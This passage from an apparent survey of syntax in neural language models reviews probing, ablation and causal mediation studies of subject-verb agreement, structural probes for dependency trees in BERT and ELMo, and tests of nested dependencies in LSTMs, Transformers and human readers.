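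The last experiment changed the activations. The researchers stopped the network just after the subject, had the probes predict the verb's number and compared the predictions with the correct answer. They then shifted the hidden activations and memory cells slightly in the direction that reduced the probes' error:

h ← h − 0.5 × ∂E/∂h

Here h is a list of activations and E is the error of the probe trained on it. The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Before the change, it gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" after "an official estimate issued in 2003". After the change, "suggests" was more probable, mainly because the probability of "suggest" had fallen. The probabilities of the words in between hardly changed. Accuracy on Gulordava and colleagues' test rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for the nonsense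 versions.

The first increase, from 78.1% to 85.4%, is a gain of only three correct choices, from 32 to 35 of the 41 original sentences. The 369 nonsense sentences provide better evidence, with an increase from about 261 to 279, although they are all variants of the same 41. The procedure relied on the correct answer, so it isn't a way to repair a network in ordinary use. It does show that the activations the probes read influence the verb. But because it shifted many units at once, it couldn't show which of them matter.

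### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues tested whether the same network spreads information about grammatical number over many units or concentrates it in a few. If a few units carry it, disabling one of them should greatly impair the network's performance. They therefore set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and retested the network each time.

The test sentences came from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs for the intact network and for the network with either unit 776 or unit 988 removed. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

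| Example | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
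| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| Wikipedia sentences from the 2016 test | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

The network performed at chance without unit 776 when a singular noun separated a plural subject from its verb, and without unit 988 when a plural noun separated a singular subject from its verb. No other unit consistently had such an effect, so Lakretz and colleagues call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit. Removing either one made little difference when the subject was right next to the verb.

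As the last row shows, disabling the singular unit made little difference on the Wikipedia sentences, so a researcher who had used only those sentences could have overlooked the unit. Researchers who look inside a network still need carefully built test sentences, because an ablation is itself a behavioral test of an altered network.

The intact network's scores also look surprisingly high compared with the 57% that Marvin and Linzen's similar LSTM scored when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb. The studies used different words, which may explain part of the gap. The scoring method may also explain part of it, since Marvin and Linzen scored whole sentences, while Lakretz and colleagues compared only the two verb forms.

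### How a unit keeps its number

A unit that stores the subject's number has to ignore any nouns that follow. The LSTM's gates make this possible. For a single unit, the memory cell C and the activation h after word t are

Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × C̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(Cₜ)

where C̃ₜ is the new value that the current word offers, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o control what the unit deletes, adds and passes on. Despite its name, a forget gate of 1 keeps all of the old value.

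The following idealized values show how the singular unit handles "the boy near the cars greets":

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | New value offered | Memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −1 |
| the | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

At "boy", the unit erases its old content and stores −1, its code for a singular subject. The input gate then stays closed, so "cars" can't overwrite the value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the unit's activation becomes tanh(−1), about −0.76. The unit has negative connections to singular verbs and positive ones to plural verbs. If its connection is −2 to "greets" and 2 to "greet", it adds about 1.5 to the score from which the network computes the probability of "greets" and subtracts about 1.5 from the score for "greet". If the input gate had been open and the forget gate closed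 at "cars", the cell would have changed to 1 and the unit would have favored "greet".

The recorded activations followed this scheme closely. The singular unit's input gate opened for singular subjects, and the plural unit's opened for plural ones. The only deviation was that the input gate stayed slightly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compounds like "car keys", where the second noun determines the number.

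### A shortcut in the same network

The intact network made no errors on "the boy greets" and similar sentences, and disabling either number unit hardly changed its accuracy, so number must also be available elsewhere in the network. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the subject's number from all memory cells except the two number units, using recordings taken just after the subject. They then applied the probe to recordings from later words in sentences where the second noun differed in number from the subject.

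The probe worked for a few words, but at the second noun its predictions were almost perfectly reversed. In "the boy near the cars", the remaining units now carried the number of "cars". The researchers identified ten such short-range units, each of which switched to the number of the latest noun. Disabling all ten together lowered accuracy on the simple sentences significantly more than disabling random sets of ten.

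So this LSTM contains a version of the nearest-noun shortcut, alongside two units that keep the subject's number despite an attractor. Its 87.2% accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" is also consistent with many other mechanisms, such as a single structural rule that sometimes fails or a mixture of several shortcuts. Marvin and Linzen's breakdown by noun number had already suggested that their LSTM combined different tendencies, but behavior alone couldn't show that separate parts of the network were responsible.

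Lakretz and colleagues also observed that the long-range units almost always held the right grammatical number even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units may have interfered. If so, these errors would be a good example of what Millière considers the closest thing to a performance error in a language model, a competing process overriding a right answer. However, Lakretz and colleagues report this only as an informal observation and leave the interaction between the two kinds of units to later work.

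### Unit 1150

The gates of the number units have to open and close at the right moments, which requires information about where the subject phrase begins and ends. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that could supply that information. For sentences with known structure, they counted how many phrases were still open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", for example, the count rises to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are".

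This count normally increases with a word's position in the sentence, so a unit that only counted words could seem to track structure. The researchers therefore selected 4,033 words for which the count and position were unrelated. A linear model using the network's activations still accounted for about 85% of the variation in the count. A small group of units contributed most to the prediction. When the researchers disabled this whole group, accuracy fell on sentences with an intervening noun, although in one of the five comparisons the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

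One unit in the group, 1150, had a particularly clear pattern. Its memory cell's activity rose from the subject until the main verb and dropped right after it. This happened when adverbs, a prepositional phrase, or even a relative clause with its own verb came between the subject and the main verb.

Unit 1150 could control the number units through its connections to their gates. It has exceptionally strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally strong negative ones to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates toward 1, which preserves the stored number, and the input gates toward 0, which blocks input from other nouns. When its activation turns negative at the end, the effect reverses and the number units can store a new subject's number.

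This is much more specific evidence of structure than a high score. It fits the weaker sense of using structure, which requires finding the subject's head noun but not building a full tree. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial shortcuts can't entirely explain how the network handles agreement, and that the network has to some extent learned to build and use structural representations. They replicated the main results in networks trained from other random starting points and with other settings.

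The argument has two gaps. The researchers left sentences with relative clauses out of the ablation tests, and recorded unit 1150's activity for only a few types of these clauses. They also didn't trace how unit 1150 detects the end of a subject phrase. It could depend on function words such as "that", and the network would then still rely on a list of cues, one step earlier in the computation. The long-range units don't follow the nearest noun, but the unit that controls them could still use some other shortcut.

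### A failure predicted in advance

A network with only one place to store a subject's number over a distance should fail when it has to store two at once. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to keep the number of "boy" for "knows" while also keeping the number of "farmer" for "watches". Given this mechanism, the network should succeed on the outer verb, "knows", and fail on the inner verb, "watches", even though the inner verb is closer to its subject.

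*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Italian. Gulordava and colleagues' Italian network handles nested sentences better than their English one, and English plural verbs look like the basic form of the verb, which is a complication.

The researchers first checked that Italian networks have a similar mechanism. They added 19 networks that differed from the original only in their random starting points. In each of the 20, they disabled the units that most affected agreement, increasing the number disabled by one each time. With plural subjects and singular attractors, removing two units reduced accuracy to chance on average, and removing several more reduced it to about 10%, because the networks then defaulted to singular verbs. The researchers also inspected the gates and found the same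 pattern in 19 networks. The mechanism was a little less concentrated than in English, since removing a single unit never reduced accuracy to chance, and some networks used one unit for both singular and plural. A separate small set of units carried grammatical gender.

The main experiment varied whether the second subject and verb come after the first pair or inside it, and whether another phrase separates the second subject from its verb. The examples are translations from Italian.

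| | Second subject next to its verb | Second subject separated from its verb |
|---|---|---|
| One pair after the other | the son says that the boy loves | the son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| One pair inside the other | the son that the boy observes avoids | the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

In the upper row, the network no longer needs the number of "son" after "says", before it has to store a second number, and it made almost no errors. In the lower left cell, a long-range unit can store the number of "son" until "avoids" while the short-range units handle "boy observes". The network made more errors here but stayed above chance. In the lower right cell, the network has to store two numbers over a long distance at once. When the two subjects differed in number, it chose the right inner verb less than half the time but still did better than chance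 on the outer verb.

A network that had lost the inner subject's number would have scored around 50%. A score below 50% fits the mechanism better, because the stored number is the outer subject's and biases the network toward the wrong form of the inner verb.

From the mechanism, researchers predicted a failure that average accuracy on ordinary text would hardly reveal, since sentences with two such dependencies are rare. Anyone could have run the test without looking inside the network, but because longer dependencies are usually thought to be harder, they would have expected more errors on the outer verb. The researchers used internal evidence to choose the behavioral test, and its results supported their account of the mechanism.

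### The same sentences for people

If people also have only a few places to store number, they should make similar errors. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* also predicts from the network's mechanism that inner dependencies are more prone to error. The Italian study tested the idea on 61 psychology students, all native speakers. Each read 540 sentences in two sessions, one word every half second, and reported any mistakes. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number, a third were correct, and the rest were fillers, many with other kinds of mistakes. An agreement error here means that a participant failed to notice a verb with the wrong number.

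One prediction was that people would have more trouble with the inner verb than the outer one when the two subjects differed in number, and they did. But Lakretz and colleagues point out that a memory-based theory of reading also seems to predict this, so the result doesn't show that people use the network's mechanism. The other prediction was that separating the inner subject from its verb would make the inner verb much harder. People made somewhat more errors in that case, but the predicted effect was not statistically significant.

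The clearest difference was in the hardest condition, where the network fell below chance and people stayed just above it (p = 0.028). Lakretz and colleagues propose that the difference may be one of degree, and that perhaps the network can track one long-distance dependency at a time while people can manage two but not three. They also mention networks trained on an artificial language with up to five levels of nesting, which failed on sentences nested more deeply than those in their training data. This suggests that more training on nested sentences can raise a network's limit without removing it.

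The comparison isn't quite even, because the network had to predict the verb while people had to spot a wrong one. The study counted only missed violations, so a person's error rate depended partly on how readily they reported mistakes. The margin is small enough that these differences could matter.

### Transformers on nested sentences

Since a Transformer's attention heads can reach back to both subjects directly, there is no obvious reason why a second long-distance dependency should overwhelm it. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa on English sentences of two kinds:

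- The keys that the man holds are ...
- The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...

On the shorter sentences, the GPT-2 models made almost no errors with "holds", and the largest did nearly as well with "are". When the three words "near the cabinet" were added, all the models fell below chance on the inner verb in at least one condition.

For GPT-2, that result occurred in only one combination, in which a singular inner subject stands between two plural nouns, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds". Agreeing with the first noun and agreeing with the nearest noun both give the wrong verb here. But both rules also fail in the opposite case, "the key that the men near the cabinet hold", and there the GPT-2 models stayed above chance. The researchers found a preference for plural verbs in nearly all the models, which probably contributed to this difference. The RoBERTa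 models and the English LSTM fell below chance in both cases.

The study also tested two Italian Transformers, which did badly even on the shorter nested sentences. The researchers suspect that these models had too little training, so their results don't help much.

Lakretz and colleagues ask whether Transformers may use strategies similar to those of the LSTM. Both fail on inner verbs, which is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Researchers had identified the relevant units in the LSTM, used them to predict the failure and then observed it. They had observed only the failure in Transformers, and noted that its internal causes were still poorly understood.

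### Two examples in the prompt

Andrew Lampinen questioned whether the comparison with people was fair. The students had received an explanation of the task and 40 practice sentences at the start of each session, and after every sentence they learned whether their answer was right. The Transformers received the beginning of a difficult sentence without any preparation.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes Lampinen's response. Lampinen tested two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two or eight example sentences before the test sentence. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences, while the larger model did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Eight examples improved both models significantly. The two-example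 prompt contained less information than the students' instructions.

Both Chinchilla models are much larger than any GPT-2 model, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of examples from that of size. But the survey *Language Model Behavior* attributes the improvement to the examples, reporting that just two can greatly reduce such errors in large autoregressive models. Two examples more plausibly show a model what kind of text to expect than teach it English agreement. This may help with a construction that is rare in ordinary writing. A prompt could also suggest a rule that works for one template, such as "agree with the second noun", but this seems less likely here because Lampinen tested several structures with different levels of nesting.

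Millière recounts that people were close to chance on their first attempts at the hard structures, so their small advantage over the LSTM may have depended on practice and feedback that no model received.

By 2026, the contrast between models and people had largely reversed. Lappin cites a 2025 argument by Oh and Linzen that current models generally outperform people on linguistic tasks because the models have nearly perfect access to all earlier text, whereas human memory is limited. On this view, nested sentences reveal a difference in how people and Transformers process language because people run out of memory when reading them.

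Lampinen's result overturns the claim that Transformers can't process these sentences, but not the explanation of the LSTM's failure. If the LSTM can store only one long-distance number, a few example sentences shouldn't help it much, because they don't add a place to store another. A behavioral failure looks the same whether a model lacks the means to solve a problem or has them and doesn't use them. Changing the prompt showed that the large Transformers had the means, while the evidence from the LSTM's units suggests that it lacks them.

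## Reading syntax out of activations

### A tree made of distances

Lakretz and colleagues traced only the subject's grammatical number through an LSTM, whereas a linguist's analysis of a sentence places every word in a tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole trees in the activations of BERT and of ELMo, an earlier model built from LSTMs. Neither model was trained on trees.

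They used dependency trees, in which every word except one attaches to a head, the word it depends on. A subject attaches to its verb, for example. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates this with "the chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but it is the chef who has no food. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though it comes right before the verb:

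was – chef – went – to – store

Anyone who knows the distance between every two words can rebuild the tree by linking the words at distance 1. Hewitt and Manning could therefore look for distances, which are easy to compute from lists of numbers. Let hᵢ be the list that some layer of the model computes for word i. The structural probe predicts the distance between words i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

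It subtracts one list from the other, multiplies the result by a table of parameters B, squares each number and adds up the squares. The same B has to work for all pairs of words in all sentences. Training looks for the B that minimizes

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ |T(i, j) − d(i, j)|

where T(i, j) is the true distance in the tree and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the sum.

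With the following invented values, the probe would be exactly right about the chef and the store:

| Word | List after multiplication by B |
|---|---|
| was | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| chef | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| went | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| to | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| store | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

"Store" and "was" differ by 1 in four places, so d = 4, while "chef" and "was" differ by 1 in only one place, so d = 1. The squared differences add up to the number of links between two words because each link in the tree changes a different number. Before multiplication by B, the lists would also contain other information, such as meaning and spelling, which B has to remove. Hewitt and Manning found that 64 to 128 numbers per word were enough after multiplication, compared with 768 or 1,024 before.

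To score the probe, they joined the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance. The score is the percentage of links in the linguists' tree that also appear in this one, ignoring direction. The last column of the table below measures how well the order of the predicted distances matches the order of the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The test sentences come from the *Wall Street Journal*.

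| Source of the distances | Links found (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's lists for single words, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same lists passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

Linking neighboring words finds almost half of the links, since many words stand next to their heads. The untrained LSTM is a more informative baseline because it mixes information from different words but has learned nothing about English. The probe found about 17 percentage points more links in ELMo than in the untrained LSTM, and this difference must come from ELMo's training.

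Newer models do not clearly do better. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports best scores of 56% to 67% for 13 probes, but it used web text and a different style of tree, so the figures are not directly comparable.

A tree of this kind would explain correct agreement, since the subject is one link from the verb and any attractor is further away. Hewitt's blog post shows the probe's output for four sentences with more and more plural attractors after a singular subject. The trees contain obvious mistakes, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stay close together, even when the verb has the wrong form. These are only a few examples, and Hewitt points out that BERT had already received the verb, so it did not have to choose one.

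### Random labels

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned. A good parser can work out a tree from the words alone. A powerful enough probe could therefore recover trees from any activations that preserve the words, even if the language model never represented a tree.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this danger. They trained probes on ELMo's activations to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. They also trained probes to find each word's head. For that control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary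 a rule that its head was always itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe only multiplies and adds, and a bilinear probe does the same with pairs of words. The other probes in the table are small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Real (%) | Random (%) | Selectivity |
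|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Neural, far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word | Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

In predicting parts of speech, the large neural probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real labels and by more than 20 points on the random ones, so its extra power was useful mainly for memorizing. In predicting syntactic heads, it did slightly better on the random task than on the real one. A control task shows that a probe could have memorized its answers, but not that it did. Still, a high score from a probe that can memorize is weak evidence about the model.

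Selectivity can also change the comparison between models. A linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on an untrained network, although its accuracy was almost the same on both (96.6% and 96.3%). Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe can easily identify the word in the untrained network and guess its part of speech from that. This is harder in ELMo's second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what the model has computed from context.

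These figures don't apply directly to the structural probe, which predicts distances between words rather than each word's head. The probe's simplicity gives some protection against memorizing, but the comparison with the untrained LSTM is better evidence that the probe detects something the model has learned.

### Encoded or used

Even a probe that had learned no syntax itself would show only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use when it predicts words. After "the keys to the cabinet", a probe can probably detect that "cabinet" is singular, but a model that follows the agreement rule should not use this to predict the verb. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews the limitations of the method, and later researchers often cite it as a warning against assuming that a model uses the information it encodes.

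Probes and a model's own probabilities can also give different results in grammar tests. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and compared them with the models' probabilities. Overall, comparing probabilities within minimal pairs worked better, a less favorable result for probes than that of *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. But probes did better on some kinds of BLiMP pairs for nearly every model. In those cases the activations seem to contain a distinction that the model's predictions only partly reflect. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, though, because they were trained for this task.

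The direct way to find out whether a model uses some information is to change that information in its activations and see whether the output changes, as Giulianelli and colleagues did with their LSTM. A less direct way is to check whether probe scores correlate with the model's behavior.

### Better trees, no better grammar

If probes reveal what models know about syntax, then models whose activations let probes recover more accurate syntax trees should do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this prediction on 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one were autoregressive, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. Seven used the context on both sides of a word, and four were versions of Google's T5, which processes one text and then generates another.

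They trained three syntax probes on each model:

- the structural probe
- an orthogonal version of it, which may only rotate the activations and then stretch or shrink them along each dimension
- a head-word probe, which predicts each word's head and so also has to get the direction of the links right

The training sentences were about 40,000 from the newspaper collection that Hewitt and Manning had used, with trees from an automatic parser. The researchers chose the layer that gave the best trees on separate newspaper sentences, then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. Scores were in a similar range on both kinds of text, so the probes did transfer to BLiMP's artificial sentences.

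Tree scores and BLiMP scores could correlate for reasons unrelated to syntax, because a model with richer activations may do better at everything. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe whose task doesn't involve sentence structure. The probe had to predict how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers whatever its context.

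They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models, with and without the control:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

Here y is a model's accuracy on BLiMP, x₁ is its score on a syntax probe and x₂ is its score on the control probe. The table gives β₁ from the first equation, with the p-value in brackets. A β₁ of 0.133 means that a tree score 10 points higher is associated with a BLiMP score 1.3 points higher. The p-values for individual phenomena are corrected for testing 13 phenomena.

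| | Structural | Orthogonal | Head-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.133 (0.117) | 0.127 (0.157) | 0.000 (0.998) |
| Reflexive agreement | 0.165 (0.019) | 0.173 (0.002) | 0.102 (1.0) |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 (1.0) | −0.119 (1.0) | −0.205 (1.0) |
| Filler-gap | −0.028 (1.0) | −0.100 (1.0) | −0.125 (1.0) |

No probe's scores were significantly related to overall accuracy. Among the 13 phenomena, only accuracy on reflexive agreement ("many girls insulted themselves") was significantly related to probe scores, and only for the structural probe and its orthogonal version. Those two probes gave very similar scores across models, so their results are closer to one finding than to two. For subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, where one would most expect a syntax tree to help, the slopes were slightly negative and far from significant.

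Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the result for reflexives is an accident. The control probe predicted accuracy on irregular forms ("Aaron broke the unicycle") about as well as the structural probe predicted accuracy on reflexives, so a probe without any syntax can also predict accuracy on a single phenomenon. This is a reason for caution, but the control probe did not predict accuracy on reflexives, and the structural probe's effect there remained significant when the control was included (p = 0.040). The control probe's success with irregular forms may not be an accident either, since choosing "broke" over "broken" depends partly on knowing individual words.

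### Looking for one link

A whole tree contains many links irrelevant to a given pair of sentences, so the researchers also looked for the critical link in four of BLiMP's hardest tests, two on agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies. In "the prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, the critical link connects "prints" and "aggravate". If the model relies on the tree the probe finds, it should tend to choose the right verb when the tree contains this link and the wrong one when the link is missing.

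In three of the four tests, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Unrelated outcomes could easily match that often. For example, if a model gets 80% of the pairs right and the probe finds half of the links, the two outcomes will match 50% of the time by chance.

However, the match rate can also be low simply because the model and the probe differ in accuracy. If a model gets 98% of the pairs right and the probe finds half of the links, the two can match at most 52% of the time, no matter how closely they are related. The models' scores varied widely on these tests, so this doesn't explain all the results, but the match rate is hard to interpret without the separate scores for the model and the probe.

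Agarwal and colleagues also compared sentences within each model. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 tests had at least five models, out of 32, with significantly better trees on the pairs they got right than on the pairs they got wrong.

The probe may be responsible for many of the missing links. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied the structural probe and an extended version of it to Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. Both probes found far more links than a comparison of the raw activations did, but they strongly favored links between nearby words. Putting two words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are big", the probe often linked the verb to both nouns, and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. Results on these sentences were somewhat better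 for BERT-large, which may be why Hewitt's examples looked better.

The probe made more mistakes when the two nouns had the same number, unlike people and language models, which have trouble with attractors. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that a difference in number helps the probe tell which noun belongs to the verb. Also, when the nouns match, linking the verb to the wrong one doesn't affect agreement, because both nouns take the same verb form.

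They offer three possible reasons for the probe's weaknesses: most links in its training data connect neighboring words, the model may store trees in a form that a linear probe distorts, or the model may represent some sentences badly. Only the last would be a gap in what the model has learned. Since current models rarely make mistakes with simple English agreement, a missing link between "keys" and "are" is probably due more to the probe than to the model.

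### One model or thirty-two

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "external targeted evaluations remain the gold standard" for revealing what models know about syntax. It is hard to disagree when the question is which sentence a model prefers, since a minimal-pair test measures that preference directly and nothing in the study suggests that a tree score could replace it. But a minimal-pair test doesn't show how the model arrives at its preference, and the missing correlation is weaker evidence about that than it may seem.

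One reason is statistical. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and the figures for the structural probe on all of BLiMP imply a correlation of about 0.28. The data are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. Many of the models are also closely related, such as the four sizes of GPT-2, so they provide less independent evidence than 32 unrelated models would.

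A correlation across models also can't show what happens inside any one of them. Suppose all 32 models choose verbs using the link between subject and verb, and all represent this link well enough to do so. Their tree scores would then differ only because of other links, and their BLiMP scores only because of other weaknesses. The correlation could be zero even though removing the link would make every model fail at agreement.

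Models may also store equally good trees in different ways, some of which are easier for a linear probe to read. For this reason, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) treats the score for each grammatical relation as a measure of how easily a probe can read that relation. Finally, a model may not need a tree. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, two units were crucial for agreement across an attractor, and a probe score averaged over all the links in a sentence would hardly reflect them.

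Comparing sentences within each model partly answers the second objection, because it doesn't depend on differences between models. It doesn't answer the objection that the probe reads trees badly. Agarwal and colleagues note that they did not change any activations, so they did not directly test whether the models use the trees. Their study does undermine the practice of treating a ranking of models by probe scores as a ranking of their grammatical ability.

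### Three hundred and thirty-seven papers

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, found a similar mismatch across the research literature. They searched systematically for experiments on syntax in Transformers published up to July 2025 and recorded more than 3,000 results from 337 papers.

Behavioral results depended on the kind of grammar tested. In the papers that gave separate BLiMP scores, the median was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for islands, quantifiers, pronoun reference and words like "ever". The best Transformer matched or beat people in 7 of the 11 categories for which scores were collected. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, which suggests a general ability more than a collection of separate skills. In 1,557 accuracy scores from outside such benchmarks, covering 113 languages, accuracy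 rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a five-level scale of how much digital material a language has.

Most studies of activations reported positive results. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Of 140 mechanistic studies, which examine parts of a model such as layers, attention heads or single units, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Neither group showed substantial differences between kinds of grammar. Graichen and colleagues see the contrast with behavioral results as further support for the view that successful probing does not reliably measure how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them.

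The contrast comes partly from how the results were scored. Behavioral results were recorded as percentages, while each probing or mechanistic study was given a label such as positive or mixed, based on what its authors reported. A probe that did slightly better than its baseline and one that was nearly perfect could both count as successes, which might hide real differences between kinds of grammar. Mechanistic studies had also rarely examined the phenomena on which models do worst. Publication bias could hide differences too. If researchers tend not to publish probes that find nothing, the success rate will look high for every kind of grammar.

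The evidence is also narrow. Of the papers, 69% studied only English, and 91% included it. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%, although the field has since turned mainly to autoregressive models. Researchers have become more cautious about probes. The number of probing studies on models that read in both directions fell from 27 in 2022, when Belinkov's review appeared, to 11 in 2023. But 81% of the methods still involved observation without intervention. The other 19% involved changing something inside a model to see how its output changed.

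## Tracing agreement through Transformers

### Swapping a noun, then a neuron

Lakretz and colleagues found their LSTM's number units by setting units to zero, which shows that a network needs a unit but not why. A unit may matter because it carries the subject's number, or because the network can't predict any verb properly without it. Causal mediation analysis separates these cases by changing only the subject's number and measuring how much of the effect on the verb passes through a given component. The method comes from statistics, where researchers use it to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020 to study gender bias, and *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied it to agreement.

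The analysis starts with the ratio of the wrong verb form to the right one, for example after "the key to the cabinets":

y = P(are | the key to the cabinets) / P(is | the key to the cabinets)

The researchers then change "key" to "keys" and compute the same ratio, with "are" still on top although it is now the right form. The total effect (TE) is the relative change:

TE = y(swapped sentence) / y(original sentence) − 1

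For the indirect effect (IE), they go back to the original sentence and change a single neuron, as researchers usually call a unit in a Transformer. They give it the value it would have had in the swapped sentence and let the model compute the rest as usual:

IE = y(original sentence, neuron from swapped sentence) / y(original sentence) − 1

They average both effects over many sentences. The numbers below are invented.

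| Input | P(is) | P(are) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| the key to the cabinets | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| the keys to the cabinets | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 |
| the key to the cabinets, one neuron swapped | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

The total effect is 30/0.1 − 1 = 299, and the neuron's indirect effect is 0.15/0.1 − 1 = 0.5. The positive sign means this neuron pushes the verb toward the subject's number. An effect of 0.5 can matter even when the total is 299, because these effects are changes in a ratio and don't simply add up. If fourteen neurons each raised the ratio by half and their effects multiplied, together they would multiply it by about 292, close to the full 300-fold change.

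### Accuracy and margin

Finlayson and colleagues analyzed GPT-2 in five sizes, from DistilGPT-2 with 6 layers to GPT-2 XL with 48, and two other Transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They sampled 300 sentence beginnings for each of six structures. In two, the verb comes right after its subject ("the athlete confuses" and "the friend that the lawyers like"). In two others, one or two adverbs separate the subject and verb ("the kids gently admire"). In the last two, a phrase or clause containing another noun separates them ("the mother behind the cars approves").

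Larger models did not have larger total effects, although the researchers expected them to because larger models generally choose the right verb form more often. When subject and verb were adjacent, total effects ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000 but did not increase with model size. With adverbs in between, the two smallest models had the largest effects, and with another noun in between, GPT-2 Medium usually did.

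This is possible because accuracy depends only on which form is more probable, while the total effect depends on how much more probable it is. Two invented models show how far the measures can diverge:

| | Right to wrong after "the key" | Right to wrong after "the keys" | Accuracy | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100% | 99 |
| Model B | 1 to 2 | 1,000 to 1 | 50% | 499 |

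Model B always prefers "are", yet its total effect is five times as large because changing the noun changes its preference more. The total effect therefore measures how strongly a model responds to the subject's number, not whether that response is enough to produce the right verb. When the effect is averaged across sentences, a few with extreme ratios can also dominate the mean.

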